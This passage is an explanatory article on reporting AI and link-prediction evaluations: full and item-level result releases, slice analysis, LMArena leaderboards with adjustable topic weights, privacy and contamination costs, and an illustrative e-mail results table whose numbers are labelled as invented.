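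Burnell and colleagues wrote at a time when few researchers published full results. They cite a 2018 analysis that found full results in only 4 percent of papers at top AI venues. Researchers had little to gain from the extra work, and many feared that others would find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funders require publication and that each set of results get an identifier that other researchers can cite, so that its creators receive credit.

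Romero and colleagues (2024) make five recommendations for dynamic link prediction:

1. Examine performance by node, edge and time interval.
2. Save the score of every positive and negative event.
3. Draw Birth-Death diagrams to see how the cutoff divides the network.
4. Include simple baselines such as EdgeBank and Preferential Attachment.
5. Plot performance over time.

Saving the scores should probably come first, because other researchers can then do much of the remaining analysis. The Wikipedia test has about 23,600 events, so with one negative per event the file would hold only about 47,000 scores. A reader could use it to calculate both a pooled and a batch-averaged AUC, or to compare new pages with old ones, but not to find out how the model would handle a different kind of negative. Scoring all 1,000 pages for every event would largely solve this, and the 24 million scores would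 fit easily on a laptop.

Romero and colleagues' list doesn't include confidence intervals or the number of events in each slice. Without them, readers can't tell whether a low score on a slice reflects poor performance or chance.

### An archive of individual answers

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call for item-level results (each model's output or score on each instance) to become a standard part of publication. They built an archive, OpenEval, to show that this is feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, though the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

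Each entry contains the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. The exact input matters because two groups may word the same question differently and get different results.

Results on individual questions can reveal slices that nobody thought to define. Jiang and colleagues examined a basic deduction test from bAbI, an older set of language tasks. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. They grouped questions on which the same models tended to succeed or fail. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some of the difference between models therefore came from which animals they tended to name rather than how well they reasoned.

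Jiang and colleagues also looked for questions on which models with high scores elsewhere did no better than weaker models, or did worse. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, still contained some such questions after expert review. These questions may have wrong answer keys or unclear wording. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they may also test an ability that the strongest models lack. Benchmark designers should therefore read these questions before deleting them, or they may remove evidence of a real weakness.

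### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Jung and colleagues let users choose the weights. They sorted the prompts from LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, into 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 small clusters. They compared the ranking on each of the 53 topics with the overall ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for servers and storage but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models were in the top five on that last topic, although none was in the overall top 20.

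In their interface, users select topics from a tree and can give some of them extra weight. The ranking updates immediately and shows each model's win rate on every chosen topic. Users can click a result to read the prompts behind it.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI models tried the interface in 45-minute interviews. Each had to choose one of ten models for a task such as customer service or tutoring. The main findings were:

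- Some results confirmed what participants believed and others contradicted it. One who considered Claude Opus the best model found Gemini Pro ahead on the topics that mattered to them.
- Participants used the narrow topics to remove irrelevant prompts. One who was choosing a model for mathematics education kept high-school and early undergraduate topics and left out more advanced ones.
- They read examples to understand why a model had won.
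- They adjusted for sample size and importance. One dismissed a 100 percent win rate because it came from too few votes.
- Several began to treat the leaderboard as an aid to their own judgement instead of a final answer.

The study shows that people can use adjustable weights sensibly, but not that this helps them choose better models. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and nobody tested the chosen models on the participants' own work.

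Reweighting votes also can't make them more reliable. Jung and colleagues examined mathematics questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly, according to two language models that checked the answers. Voters preferred the correct answer only 74 percent of the time. For a tutoring program, a score based on correct answers would be better than any weighting of these votes.

### What detailed reporting costs

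Labelling every instance is laborious, and deciding which features to label takes expertise. Link prediction needs less of this work because software can compute a pair's past contact, a node's history and the date from the events.

Privacy can be a harder problem, because a file of scored e-mails shows who wrote to whom and when. Even if names are replaced with numbers, someone who knows a few of a person's contacts might recognise that person from the pattern. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers can't release some results for this reason. Those researchers can still publish slice scores, as long as no slice is small enough to identify someone.

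Published questions may also end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret, giving access only to verified researchers, or delaying publication. They also say a public list of test questions would help developers remove them from training data, but this relies on developers to remove the questions and report that they did. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most language models have no public figures on how much of a test appeared in their training data, and outsiders can't measure this without access to that data. Secret or delayed questions are therefore safer. The drawback is small for the usual link-prediction benchmarks, whose events are already public.

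More slices and adjustable weights also give developers more ways to make their own model look better. In the e-mail example, A's developer could advertise the weighted mean and B's developer the plain mean, and both would be accurate. Publishing the slices and weights before the test and reporting every slice afterwards both make this harder. Users who choose their own weights can mislead themselves too. Jung and colleagues warn that those weights may reflect narrow goals or an organisation's biases.

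### A results table for link prediction

The following table shows how a paper could report a new model. **All the numbers are invented.** The test covers twelve weeks of e-mail in a company of 300 people. For each message, the model ranks every possible receiver, and the score is the percentage of messages whose true receiver is in the top 10. EdgeBank breaks ties at random.

| Slice | Messages | Senders | New model | EdgeBank | Difference in points (95% interval) |
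|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All messages** | 10,000 | 200 | 65.5 | 60.5 | +5.0 (3.4 to 6.6) |
| **Every sender weighted equally** | 10,000 | 200 | 51.0 | 50.0 | +1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) |
| *Edge type* | | | | | |
| Repeat contact | 7,500 | 190 | 82.0 | 80.0 | +2.0 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| First contact | 2,500 | 170 | 16.0 | 2.0 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.5) |
| *Sender's earlier messages* | | | | | |
| 0–9 | 400 | 60 | 25.0 | 30.0 | −5.0 (−13.0 to 3.0) |
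| 10–99 | 2,600 | 110 | 59.6 | 55.8 | +3.8 (0.9 to 6.7) |
| 100 or more | 7,000 | 90 | 70.0 | 64.0 | +6.0 (4.0 to 8.0) |
| *Time window* | | | | | |
| Weeks 1–4 | 4,500 | 180 | 70.0 | 60.0 | +10.0 (7.6 to 12.4) |
| Weeks 5–8 (holiday) | 1,500 | 120 | 52.0 | 58.0 | −6.0 (−9.6 to −2.4) |
| Weeks 9–12 | 4,000 | 175 | 65.5 | 62.0 | +3.5 (1.2 to 5.8) |

The new model places 500 more true receivers in the top 10 than EdgeBank does, and 350 of them are first contacts. A company that mainly wants to help people find new colleagues to write to would benefit more from the model than readers would expect from the overall difference, although it still misses 84 percent of first contacts.

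The average employee may gain nothing, because the interval includes zero when every sender counts equally. The lead measured across all messages comes mostly from people who write a lot. There is too little data on new senders to show which method is better for them.

During the holiday, the new model does worse than EdgeBank, and the difference remains significant after correcting for eight slices. The model also does worse in the last four weeks than in the first four, while EdgeBank improves slightly. The later messages were therefore probably not harder in general, and the model may be going out of date. The researchers could test this by retraining the model on more recent messages and scoring it on the last four weeks again.

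The caption should give the cutoff date, the list of possible receivers, the number of training runs and the date the researchers chose the slices. It should also explain how they calculated the intervals, for instance by resampling senders. If privacy allows, the paper should come with a file that lists, for every message and possible receiver, the time, sender, receiver, each method's score and whether that person received the message.
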